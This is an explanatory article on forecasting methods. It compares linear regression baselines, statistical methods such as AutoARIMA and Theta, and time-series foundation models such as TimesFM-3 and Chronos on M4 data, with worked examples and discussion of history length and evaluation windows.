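The first step is to cut the history into pairs of past and future values. The lookback length is the number of past values in each pair. With a lookback of 2 and a horizon of 1, the six known values of the invented yearly series (100, 110, 105, 115, 120 and 130) give four pairs.

The second step is to normalise the pairs, so that pairs from low and high stretches of the series are comparable. A simple way is to subtract the latest past value from every value in the pair.

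| Past values | Next value | Earlier past value, normalised | Next value, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110 | 105 | −10 | −5 |
| 110, 105 | 115 | 5 | 10 |
| 105, 115 | 120 | −10 | 5 |
| 115, 120 | 130 | −5 | 10 |

The later past value always becomes zero, which leaves one input. The third step is to find the slope and constant that minimize the sum of squared errors over the four pairs. The slope is 0.667 and the constant is 8.33. For the forecast, the latest two values, 120 and 130, become −10 and 0. The predicted change is 8.33 − 10 × 0.667, or about 1.7, so the forecast is 131.7. Using that forecast as the newest past value gives 138.9 for the second year. The true values are 135 and 140, but with only four pairs, the forecasts are this close largely by luck.

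The same calculation works for longer lookbacks and horizons. Let each row of a matrix $X$ hold the normalised past values of one pair, let the matching row of $Y$ hold its future values, and subtract each column's average. The coefficients are

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. A positive $\lambda$ gives ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. $W$ has one column for each future step, so a program can forecast every step directly instead of feeding earlier forecasts back in.

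In the example, $X^\top X$ is 150 and $X^\top Y$ is 100, so the slope is $100/(150+\lambda)$. A penalty of $\lambda = 50$ lowers the slope from 0.667 to 0.5. A very large penalty brings it close to zero, and the forecast approaches the last value plus the average change of 5. That forecast happens to be exactly right in this example. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) describes ridge regression as particularly suitable when several past values carry overlapping information, as neighbouring months usually do.

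Extending a straight line fitted to the series over time is a different method from regression on past values, and it forecasts badly. On the short-horizon GIFT-Eval tasks in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), such a line has a relative error of 1.1 to 2.0, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for TimesFM-3.

### Many names for one method

Foundation model papers often include a linear baseline called DLinear, and other researchers have proposed NLinear, RLinear and FITS. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) proves that all four are linear regressions, some with a mild restriction.

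DLinear splits the past values $x$ into a moving average and a remainder, applies separate coefficients to each part and adds the results. But a moving average is itself a weighted sum of the past values, $Dx$, so the forecast (leaving out the constant) is

$$B(x - Dx) + C\,Dx = (B - BD + CD)\,x$$

This is again a weighted sum of the past values, and a suitable choice of $B$ and $C$ can produce any weights. FITS converts the series into waves of different frequencies, applies coefficients to the waves and converts them back. Each step is linear, so the forecast is also a linear function of the past values.

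NLinear subtracts the latest value, as in the example above, which forces the coefficients on the past values to sum to one. The example's forecast is 0.667 times the earlier value plus 0.333 times the later one, plus 8.33, so raising the whole series by 50 raises the forecast by 50. RLinear has the same restriction, but its constant grows with the standard deviation of the past values.

Toner and Darlow tested the variants at horizons of 96 to 720 steps on eight datasets: four of electricity transformer readings and one each of electricity consumption, road traffic, weather and exchange rates. The exact solution was more accurate than versions trained by gradual adjustment in 23 of 32 settings, usually by a small margin. Normalisation sometimes had a much larger effect. At 720 steps, it cut the squared error from 0.900 to 0.380 on one set of hourly transformer data, but raised it slightly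 on electricity consumption, from 0.197 to 0.203.

The study included neither M4 nor any foundation model. But it implies that a linear baseline's strength depends mostly on the lookback, the normalisation and the training data, so readers can infer little about that strength from the baseline's name.

### Why short series need pooling or a penalty

A series of $n$ values gives $n - L - H + 1$ training pairs, where $L$ is the lookback and $H$ is the horizon. The horizon for monthly M4 series is 18. A lookback of 24 covers two yearly cycles and requires 25 coefficients, including the constant, for each future step.

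| Monthly history | Training pairs |
|---|---|
| 42 months (shortest in M4) | 1 |
| 48 months | 7 |
| 202 months (median in M4) | 161 |
| 281 months (median in Ebrahim and colleagues' sample) | 240 |
| All 48,000 series together | 8.4 million |

With seven pairs and 25 coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the history perfectly, including its random noise, so a perfect fit does not indicate a good forecast. Predicting one month at a time does not solve the problem, because it yields only 24 pairs, one fewer than the number of coefficients.

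Least squares has a unique solution for a series of 281 months, but neighbouring pairs share 41 of their 42 values, so the 240 pairs carry much less information than 240 independent ones. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) suggests that ordinary least squares realistically needs 10 to 100 times as many observations as coefficients. For 25 coefficients, that means 250 to 2,500 months.

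A ridge penalty always gives a unique solution. But on a very short series, a penalty strong enough to suppress the noise also removes most of what the regression could have learned, so the forecast is close to the last value plus the average change.

The alternative is pooling, which fits one set of coefficients to all the series together. The pairs from all monthly M4 series go into the same matrix, giving 8.4 million pairs for the same 25 coefficients per step. Fitting each series separately would take 1.2 million coefficients per step.

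Montero-Manso and Hyndman explain the benefit with a bound on how much worse a method can do on new data than on the data used to fit it. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the fitted data and $E_{\text{out}}$ the expected error on new data, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K$ is the number of series, $N$ the effective number of observations in each, and $M$ the number of options the method chooses from. $M$ is 3 if a pooled method picks one of three forecasting rules for the whole dataset, and $3^K$ if a separate method picks one of the three for each series. For the separate method, $\log M$ is $K \log 3$, so the $K$ cancels and adding series barely reduces the risk of overfitting. For the pooled method, that risk shrinks towards zero as series are added.

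A pooled regression can therefore use a long lookback or extra terms that would make a regression fitted to one series overfit. The bound assumes that the series are independent, which is doubtful for economic data. It also leaves out the other side of the trade-off, which is that a single rule for 48,000 series may fit many of them badly.

### Pooled regression on M4

Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested pooled regression on M4 before any of the foundation models existed. In one experiment they used all 100,000 series and forecast one step ahead. The shortest series has 13 values, which limited the lookback to 12.

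| Method | MASE, one step ahead |
|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.762 |
| Neural network, one per frequency | 0.763 |
| AutoETS | 0.764 |
| Theta | 0.775 |
| Linear regression, one per frequency | 0.856 |
| Linear regression, one for all of M4 | 0.928 |

Linear regression's error is 12% higher than AutoARIMA's with a separate model for each frequency, and 22% higher with one model for the whole dataset. The neural network with the same lookback matches the statistical methods, so the regression does worse partly because a single linear rule is too rigid for such varied series.

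The short lookback is another part of the explanation. On monthly data from M1, the first of the M competitions, the error fell by almost 30% when the lookback grew from 12 to 13 months. This is likely because 13 values let the regression forecast January by adding the previous year's December-to-January change to the latest December value. With a 25-month lookback, the pooled regression beat all the statistical methods in the comparison.

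Longer lookbacks also helped on M4. In a test on up to 2,000 series per frequency, a pooled regression beat the separately fitted statistical methods at every frequency once its lookback was long enough. However, each lookback was scored only on series long enough for it, so the results for the longest lookbacks exclude the short series, where regression has the most difficulty.

A pooled regression with a lookback of 14 beat Theta on the full set of 24,000 quarterly series. A single regression on the monthly series came close to the statistical methods. Montero-Manso and Hyndman then divided the monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted one regression to each, which beat both the single regression and the statistical methods. Series in a random group are no more alike than those in the full set, so the gain must come from having more coefficients, as the single regression had too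 few to make use of all the data.

The most striking result is on the yearly data, where a pooled regression on 12 past values and their squares (24 coefficients) had a MASE of 3.01, which would have ranked second in the competition. The squared terms mean the model is not strictly linear. Its MASE is 17% lower than that of the largest original Chronos model in Ansari and colleagues' tests, but unlike Chronos, the regression was trained on the yearly M4 histories.

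### A direct comparison with a Chronos model

Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, tested linear regression and a recent foundation model, Chronos2-Synth, on the same M4 data. They used the 29,000 quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series, 83% of which are quarterly. Chronos2-Synth is a version of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic data, which rules out contamination.

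The study measured the effect of preprocessing by running each method with 16 combinations of transformations. Differencing, the ARIMA step that replaces values with their changes, helped regression most. The table compares results on the original and the differenced series.

| Method | MASE, original | MASE, differenced | sMAPE, original | sMAPE, differenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 2.27 | 10.93 | 9.73 |
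| Chronos2-Synth | 2.29 | 2.09 | 9.21 | 9.43 |
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.23 | 9.79 | 9.49 |
| ETS | 2.25 | 2.40 | 9.52 | 10.29 |
| Theta | 2.22 | 2.60 | 9.29 | 12.25 |

On the original series, the regression's MASE is 25% higher than that of Chronos2-Synth. Differencing lowers the regression's MASE to the level Chronos2-Synth reaches on the original series, but it also improves Chronos2-Synth, so the regression's error is still 9% higher when both use differencing. In sMAPE, the regression's differenced score is still 6% higher than the best Chronos2-Synth score in the table. ARIMA, ETS and Theta also beat the regression on both measures when each method uses its better setting.

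Differencing helps because it forces the coefficients on the original values to sum to one, as NLinear does. Suppose the coefficients of an unrestricted regression sum to 0.95, and a series has climbed from an average of 600 to 1,000. The first forecast then drops by 5% of the difference, or 20, and later forecasts drop further. ARIMA and Chronos-2 have this kind of preprocessing built in, so a test on raw data puts plain regression at a disadvantage, as Galindo Padilha and colleagues argue.

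The regression also had a short lookback, which the researchers took from an earlier benchmark and did not tune. It was four values for quarterly series, seven for daily and 24 for hourly. Montero-Manso and Hyndman needed 14 quarterly values to beat Theta.

Galindo Padilha and colleagues describe these regressions as pooled and report a second set fitted to each series separately. For ten of the 16 preprocessing combinations, the two sets of MASE scores are identical to three digits, even where the error reached $10^{37}$. Different fitting methods should not produce such matches. Training time per series was also nearly the same (0.12 and 0.14 seconds), while pooling cut XGBoost's from about 3 seconds to 0.06. So the "pooled" regressions were probably fitted one series at a time, and the study provides little evidence about pooling them.

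Its scores are also hard to compare with other studies' scores. Seasonal naive should average about 1.86 over these 29,000 series, based on the results Stepka and colleagues list for each frequency, and that would beat every method in the table. The study may give the four frequencies equal weight, which would make the 773 weekly and hourly series half of the score, or it may scale the errors differently.

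The paper's headline result, that better preprocessing reduces errors by 27% to 87%, comes from choosing the best of the 16 combinations for each series after seeing the test values, which no forecaster could do. This favors unstable methods, because their 16 forecasts differ most. It reduces one neural network's MASE from 31.88 to 1.13. Even with this advantage, the regression's MASE is 1.48, compared with 1.39 for Chronos2-Synth.

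### Tuned regression on other benchmarks

*Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, makes a stronger claim for regression. It reports that a carefully tuned linear regression beats Chronos Base (the original 200-million-parameter Chronos) and iTransformer (a neural network trained on each dataset) on GIFT-Eval. The abstract gives no separate scores for the six M4 tasks and no details of the tuning or the windows, so the result shows only that regression can do well on average over a collection that includes M4.

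The paper argues that the usual baselines, such as seasonal naive and DLinear, are too easy to beat. Toner and Darlow showed that DLinear is a linear regression, so another linear regression can only improve on it through choices such as the lookback, the normalisation and the penalty.

Chronos Base is also outdated and less accurate than Chronos-Bolt. On GIFT-Eval, Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-Bolt's MASE is 19.2% below seasonal naive's and Chronos-2's is 30.2% below. Chronos-2's error is therefore about 14% lower than Chronos-Bolt's, so a regression could beat Chronos Base and still be much less accurate than the current models.

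Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, argue that tuning how the data is prepared can close most of the gap between linear and much larger models with far less computation. They searched over the lookback, the normalisation, the ridge penalty and ways of adding artificial training examples. They chose ridge regression because its exact solution lets a large search run with little computation. Their eight benchmarks include weather records and electrical transformer readings, but not M4.

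Most M4 series are too short for the long lookbacks that suit such data. Toner and Darlow, for example, used 720 past values to forecast 336 hourly transformer readings. A single training pair of that size needs at least 1,056 values, far more than most M4 series have. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports good results for linear models on cloud-computing data, but results from such long, regular series may not carry over to M4.

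### Is a trained regression a fair opponent?

Supporters of foundation models can reasonably object that a pooled regression has an easier task than a zero-shot model. The regression trains on thousands of series from the dataset it will forecast, and a tuned one also has a lookback and penalty chosen to suit that dataset.

A regression fitted to one series with fixed settings uses only the history of that series, as Theta, AutoARIMA and the foundation models do, so the objection does not apply to it. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) tests such a regression, an autoregression fitted only to the values that each foundation model received as input. At horizons of 96 and 192 steps, its average error was only marginally higher than the foundation models'.

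Theory also gives a reason to expect similar accuracy from linear regression and the foundation models. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer cannot beat the best linear predictor, in expected squared error, on series that follow a linear rule plus noise. The gap between them shrinks as the context grows, but no faster than in proportion to the inverse of the context length. The proof covers transformers with linear attention, whereas Chronos and TimesFM are non-linear, and real M4 series need not follow a linear rule.

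The objection to pooled regression is sound if the question is what a model can do on an unfamiliar series. A shop with a single new product has nothing to pool. Pooled regression should then be compared with other methods trained on M4 histories, such as Smyl's hybrid and FFORMA. But many organisations that forecast at scale already have thousands of related series, and they need to know which method has the lower error, including methods that need training. Salesforce's GIFT-Eval benchmark allows for both situations by providing training and validation data for each dataset, so that it can include both trained and zero-shot methods.

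Tuning is legitimate if researchers choose the settings on held-out parts of the histories. If they choose the lookback with the lowest error in the official test period, the score overstates the model's accuracy. Plotting the test error for every lookback makes this mistake easy to make.

*Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, describes PCA+Linear, which combines principal component analysis (PCA) with linear regression. PCA finds a small set of basic shapes that, added together in different amounts, approximate most stretches of a series. PCA+Linear uses the same shapes for all datasets but fits a separate linear regression on top for each one. The paper reports accuracy competitive with leading foundation models, though its abstract names no datasets. Because the regression trains on the target dataset, this result supports the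 practical case for training but does not show that a linear model can forecast zero-shot.

A linear regression could in principle be zero-shot too. For example, the rule "twice the last value minus the one before" continues any straight line exactly without being fitted to it. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that pooled regressions on M1, M3, M4 and tourism data had very similar coefficients, with large weights at the seasonal lags. A regression fitted to the other three collections might therefore forecast M4 well without any training on it.

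*Super-Linear* (2025) follows this approach on a larger scale. It pretrains a set of linear forecasters and mixes their outputs, using 2.5 million parameters in total. On GIFT-Eval, its MASE is 16% lower than that of TTM, the next smallest model compared, and it is competitive with much larger models, including an earlier TimesFM. The comparison predates TimesFM-3 and gives only the overall score, so it doesn't show how accurate Super-Linear is on M4. Still, if a mixture of linear rules can come this close to larger models without training on the target data, much of what those models learned in pretraining may also be linear.

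## How does the choice of window change the ranking?

On M4's monthly series, the amount of history each method receives has so far changed the ranking more than the choice of test period. Forecasting papers use the word "window" for both. For example, a test might give every method the last 48 months of a series and score its forecasts for the following 18. For linear regression, the amount of history also includes the lookback length.

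### Shorter histories

Ebrahim and colleagues repeated their test on the official period of 1,000 monthly series, but gave each method only the last 24, 48 or 96 months before the forecast origin. They calculated the MASE denominator from the full history each time, so a method's score changes only if its forecasts change.

| Method | Full history | Last 96 | Last 48 | Last 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
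| TiRex | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.956 | 1.027 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.917 | 0.935 | 0.952 | 1.087 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 1.050 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 0.942 | 0.961 | 1.046 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.955 | 1.096 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.939 | 0.979 | 1.019 | 1.175 |
| AutoETS | 0.966 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.129 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.971 | 0.965 | 1.023 | 1.158 |
| Theta | 1.006 | 1.003 | 1.011 | 1.150 |
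| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With 24 months of history, TimesFM-3's error is 5% lower than the combination's and 11% lower than AutoARIMA's, and TiRex's is slightly lower than TimesFM-3's. With 48 months, the combination does about as well as these two models. The study did not test whether the 24-month differences could be due to chance. Pretraining alone does not explain them, since Chronos-Bolt is also pretrained but does worse than AutoETS and Theta on the shortest histories.

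Of the three automatic statistical methods, AutoARIMA is the most sensitive to the amount of history. It is the most accurate of the three with the full history and the least accurate with 24 or 48 months. A study that used it as the only baseline could therefore report a lead of 1% or 11% for TimesFM-3, depending on how much history the methods received.

The likely reason is seasonality. Two years of data contain each calendar month only twice, so a method can hardly tell a regular December peak from two unusual Decembers. A seasonal ARIMA model usually subtracts from each value the value one year earlier, which leaves only 12 of the 24 observations. A seasonal ETS model must estimate a separate starting value for almost every month, and AutoETS accepts these extra parameters only if they lower its selection criterion. Leaving out a constant, the criterion for models with additive errors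 is

$$\text{AICc} = n\log S + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $S$ the sum of squared one-step errors and $k$ the number of parameters. Simple exponential smoothing has three parameters, and a version with an additive monthly pattern has 15. With 24 observations, the two penalty terms add up to 7.2 for the simple model and 90 for the seasonal one. The seasonal model is chosen only if it makes $S$ about 31 times smaller. With 48 observations, a reduction by a factor of 2.2 is enough.

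This explanation is consistent with how AutoARIMA and AutoETS handled 400 simulated series with strong yearly cycles. Given 24 months of data, AutoARIMA selected a seasonal model for none of the series and AutoETS for 17. Given 48 months, AutoARIMA selected one for all 400 and AutoETS for 396. Ebrahim and colleagues got almost the same result with a second software library. A foundation model does not have to estimate a seasonal pattern from the series alone, because its training data included many yearly cycles. That may be why it does better with two years of data, though nobody can confirm this from the model's parameters.

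Foundation models also need enough history. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports high errors for building occupancy when the models received 48 hours of history or less, at most two daily cycles. Accuracy improved as the context grew to five working days. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces another foundation model, reports that cutting the context to 64 values raised the error by 42% on hourly data but by only 3.7% on daily and less frequent data. Those 64 values cover fewer than three daily cycles in hourly data but nine weekly cycles in daily data.

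Trends can cause a similar problem. When Ansari and colleagues gave the original Chronos the first 120 months of a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, its forecast levelled off even though the series had been growing. With 144 months, the forecast followed the growth more closely. This weakness may have contributed to Chronos's poor results on M4's yearly series, which average only 31 past values.

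The 24-month result does not describe any series in M4, where the shortest monthly history has 42 values and the shortest quarterly history covers four yearly cycles. It is more relevant to a company with two years of sales data. The 48- and 96-month columns are a better guide to M4's shorter monthly series. In those columns, TimesFM-3 leads AutoARIMA by 6% and 4%, respectively, but is within 1% of the combination. These results are still an approximation, because a long series cut short may differ from one that began recently.

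### Minimum lengths and context limits

The ten-year minimum in the test above helps AutoARIMA a little, because it excludes the shorter series, on which AutoARIMA is weakest. These make up almost a third of M4's monthly series. If they behaved like the long series cut to 96 months, TimesFM-3's lead over AutoARIMA on all monthly series would be 2.0% instead of 1.1%. If they behaved like the long series cut to 48 months, it would be 2.6%. The minimum makes almost no difference to the comparison with the combination, since TimesFM-3 and the combination would be within 0.3% of each other in both cases.

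A context limit instead removes the oldest values of long series. The table combines the limits of several foundation models with the lengths of M4 histories. The limits for Chronos-Bolt, Moirai-2.0, Toto and TimesFM-2.5 are those used to run the models on GIFT-Eval, as reported in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026).

| Model | Longest context | M4 histories that exceed it |
|---|---|---|
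| Original Chronos, first TimesFM | 512 | Average weekly, daily and hourly series |
| Chronos-Bolt | 2,048 | Average daily series, longest weekly and monthly series |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4,000 | Longest daily series |
| Toto | 4,096 | Longest daily series |
| TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3 | 15,360 | None |

Even the 512-value limit has little effect on M4 as a whole, because only 5,000 of its series are weekly, daily or hourly, and most of the others are much shorter than 512 values. On GIFT-Eval, where many series are longer, the effect of such a limit varies by model. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* reports that cutting histories to 512 values raised the MASE of a new model, Timestral-209M, by 29%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 54%. For the four models whose settings appear above, it reports no significant effect on the first set of tasks alone after correction for multiple tests.

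Benchmarks also limit how much history the statistical methods receive, usually to save computing time. *GIFT-Eval* gave them at most the last 1,000 values of each series, but tuned Moirai's context length over four options from 1,000 to 8,000. On M4, the limit mostly affects daily series, where it probably does little harm because the statistical methods treat those series as non-seasonal. On five-minute data, however, 1,000 values cover only three and a half days, so a statistical method cannot learn a weekly cycle.

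Another approach is to give the classical and pretrained models the same fixed context. The *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (2025) does this, fitting AutoARIMA to the same 512 or 1,024 values that the foundation models receive. This is fair if a user has no more data than that. If longer records exist, AutoARIMA loses data it could have used and has no pretraining to compensate.

More history does not always improve forecasts. Theta and Chronos-Bolt were slightly more accurate on the monthly M4 series with 96 months than with the full history. On daily COVID-19 deaths, the model in *$t_0$* scored 22% better with the last 64 days than with all 182, probably because the early pandemic followed a different pattern.

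### One forecast origin or several

M4 uses a single forecast origin per series. An invented yearly series shows how much the results can depend on where that origin falls: 100, 110, 105, 115, 120, 130, 135, 140. The table compares a naive forecast, which repeats the last value, with a drift forecast, which adds the average past change for each year ahead. Each error is an average over the two years scored.

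| Origin | Years scored | Naive error | Drift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 2 | 3 and 4 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| After year 4 | 5 and 6 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| After year 6 | 7 and 8 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The naive forecast wins from the first origin but loses from the other two. Testing from several successive origins is called rolling-origin evaluation.

M4's large number of series partly makes up for using only one forecast origin per series, because lucky and unlucky origins tend to average out. The competition can therefore show which method is more accurate on average for series like these, but not which is most reliable for a particular series over time. Events that affect many series at once are also a problem. If the test periods of thousands of economic series fall in the same recession, methods that forecast slow growth will do well on all of them, and the large number of series will make the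 result look more certain than it is.

Ebrahim and colleagues ran a rolling-origin evaluation on their 1,000 monthly series. They forecast 18 months from each of up to three origins per series, spaced 12 months apart, which gave 2,932 test windows. The last window for each series is the official period. They planned this evaluation in writing before making any forecasts and added the official-period ranking and the shortened histories later, so they had less room to choose the rolling-origin comparison based on its results.

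The table shows MASE. The last column is an estimate from the other two, assuming that every series had three windows.

| Method | Official period | All periods | Two earlier periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.929 | 0.907 | 0.90 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 | 0.914 | 0.91 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.939 | 0.923 | 0.92 |
| AutoETS | 0.966 | 0.951 | 0.94 |
| Theta | 1.006 | 0.970 | 0.95 |
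| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.280 | 1.27 |

TimesFM-3 ties with the combination in the official period but is slightly behind it over all periods, and TimesFM-3's lead over Theta shrinks from 8% to 6%. The order of the other methods stays the same, so the choice of period matters mainly when two methods are close.

Every method has a higher error in the official period, so comparing scores from papers that used different periods can be misleading. For example, AutoARIMA's 0.923 over all periods looks better than TimesFM-3's 0.929 in the official period, but TimesFM-3 is more accurate when both are scored on the same periods.

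TimesFM-3's uncertainty estimates also look less impressive in the rolling evaluation. Its quantile loss is the lowest of the six methods, at 0.363, but the combination's is almost the same, at 0.365. In the official period, TimesFM-3's interval score, which uses only the 10th and 90th percentiles, was 5% better than the combination's. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals were again too narrow, containing 76.5% of the true values, compared with 80.1% for the combination.

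The M4 teams submitted forecasts only for the official period, so this comparison has no scores for FFORMA or Smyl's hybrid. It is unknown whether the two methods would keep their lead over the foundation models in other periods.

### Overlapping windows and significance

The three test windows of a series start 12 months apart and each cover 18 months, so consecutive windows share six months. An unexpected jump in those months affects two scores. Treating all 2,932 windows as independent would therefore make differences between methods look more certain than they are.

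A simple formula shows the size of the problem. Suppose there are $N$ series with $k$ windows each, and the difference between two methods' errors has a correlation of $\rho$ between any two windows of the same series. The average difference is then only as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent windows. With 1,000 series, three windows each and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), this comes to 1,500 windows instead of 3,000. A calculation that ignored the correlation would give a standard error 29% too small.

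Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this by averaging each series' errors over its windows and testing the 1,000 averages. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than seasonal naive, Theta and AutoETS. It beat AutoARIMA on 52.6% of the series and the combination on 48.5%, but neither difference was significant. Averaging accounts for correlation within a series but not between series, so a shock that hit many series at once could still make differences look more significant than they are.

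The researchers had planned to use the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the errors of two methods over time, but dropped it because three origins per series are too few for it to detect a difference. A company that wants to know which method is best for one important series would need many more origins.

### How many windows do the benchmarks use for M4?

In the Chronos benchmark, Ansari and colleagues used one test window per M4 series, made up of the last values in the series and equal in length to the forecast horizon. *GIFT-Eval* reserves about the last 10% of each dataset for testing and divides it into windows that do not overlap. Long series, such as daily births in the United States, have as many as 20 windows, but M4's yearly, quarterly, monthly, weekly and daily series have only one each, and its hourly series have two.

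Most published M4 scores for foundation models therefore come from the same final stretch of each series. If several studies agree on a ranking, that shows the calculation is repeatable, but not that the ranking would hold in another period.

But adding earlier periods can introduce contamination. The first of GIFT-Eval's two hourly windows covers the 48 hours before M4's official test period. Those hours were in the original Chronos's training data, so half of its GIFT-Eval score on this task comes from values it had trained on. TimesFM-3 is the only foundation model in the rolling-origin evaluation on monthly series, so that evaluation avoids this problem if Google's account of TimesFM-3's training data is correct. The same evaluation would test the original Chronos on months it had trained on.

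## Which properties of a series decide which side wins?

TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA perform almost equally well on M4's monthly series, but large wins and losses on individual series can cancel out in an average. Such wins and losses are hard to explain in real data because nobody knows what rule produced a given series. With simulated series, the rule is known, and no model can have trained on them because they did not exist before the test.

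### Nine kinds of simulated series

Ebrahim and colleagues wrote nine rules for generating series and produced 200 series from each rule at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values). Some rules match ARIMA or ETS exactly, and others match neither. Each method then forecast the next 12 values of each of the 7,200 series. The researchers fixed the rules, methods and error measures in a written protocol before making any forecasts.

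The table shows how far TimesFM-3's MASE is above or below AutoARIMA's. Negative figures mean that TimesFM-3 is more accurate.

| Kind of series | 24 values | 48 | 96 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation around a fixed level | −5% | −2% | −1% | −1% |
| The same, with short-lived shocks | −2% | −4% | −4% | +1% |
| Upward drift | −12% | −9% | +2% | +2% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | −42% | +28% | +27% | +31% |
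| Level, trend and season (ETS) | −27% | +14% | +4% | +10% |
| Sudden jump in level | +1% | −11% | −6% | +1% |
| S-shaped growth | +5% | −30% | −28% | −6% |
| Occasional sales between zeros | −22% | −26% | −26% | −26% |
| Alternating calm and volatile spells | −4% | 0% | +1% | +1% |

Seasonality matters most. With 24 values, or two yearly cycles, AutoARIMA fits no seasonal pattern and does badly, much as it did on shortened M4 histories. With four or more cycles, its error on the seasonal ARIMA series is 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. (The table shows this gap as 27% to 31% because it measures from AutoARIMA's lower error.)

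Unlike TimesFM-3, AutoARIMA was given the seasonal period of 12, but this may not explain the gap between them. TimesFM-3's error rose in seven of the eight seasonal tests when the month of the year was added as an input.

AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 perform similarly on series that fluctuate around a fixed level, even though the true model is among those AutoARIMA can choose. AutoARIMA loses its advantage when it has to choose the model. An ARIMA given the correct number of past values and errors to use beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 tests. On the shortest non-seasonal ARIMA series, having to choose the model raised AutoARIMA's error by 10% to 14%.

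TimesFM-3's consistent lead on series of occasional sales is irrelevant to M4, where all values are positive. The lead is also misleading, because about 70% of the values in the sales series are zero, and always forecasting zero gives an even lower MASE than TimesFM-3 does.

### Typical and worst cases

The nine rules and four lengths make 36 scenarios. Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's MASE by that of the most accurate method in the same scenario, so the best possible ratio is 1. The last column leaves out the two scenarios with only two seasonal cycles.

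| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst, without two-cycle series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

In its worst scenario, TimesFM-3 has 1.31 times the lowest error, while every statistical method has at least 2.2 times the lowest error in at least one scenario. This makes TimesFM-3 a safe choice for someone with many different series and no time to examine each one. The other foundation models are less safe, with worst ratios of 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, so pretraining alone does not prevent large errors.

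Theta does worst on seasonal series whose pattern gradually changes. It estimates one fixed seasonal pattern from the whole history, so a longer history makes its forecasts of these series worse. AutoETS's 2.72 is partly due to a software fault. On the same series, another program's version of ETS had a MASE of 1.04 instead of 2.41.

AutoARIMA's worst ratio also depends on whether seasonal naive is given the period. When it is, seasonal naive is the best method on series with two cycles, because it repeats last year's values without estimating anything. The researchers repeated the experiment with randomly drawn parameters and used a statistical test to decide whether each series was seasonal. The test needs three cycles, so the software treated the shortest series as non-seasonal. On the shortest seasonal ARIMA series, AutoARIMA's MASE stayed at 2.30, but seasonal naive's rose from 1.09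 to 4.26, and TimesFM-3 became the best method at 1.45. Because the best competing forecast was now worse, AutoARIMA's worst ratio fell to 1.58, almost the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. The original setup is more realistic for M4, where the period is known.

TimesFM-3's advantage in the worst case also fades at longer horizons. In a version with 48 steps, and leaving out the S-shaped series, the worst ratios were:

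| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

M4's monthly horizon of 18 steps is within the range where TimesFM-3 is safer, and only the hourly series have a horizon longer than 24 steps. On the longest S-shaped series, which had already levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 also forecast a decline. AutoARIMA's error over the 48 steps was less than a third of TimesFM-3's, and seasonal naive's error was even lower.

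### Weak and strong trends

Most M4 series have a trend, and a second study tests how much this matters. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, measured trend by first splitting a series into a smooth trend $T$, a seasonal pattern and a remainder $R$. Trend strength is

$$F_T = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(T+R)}\right)$$

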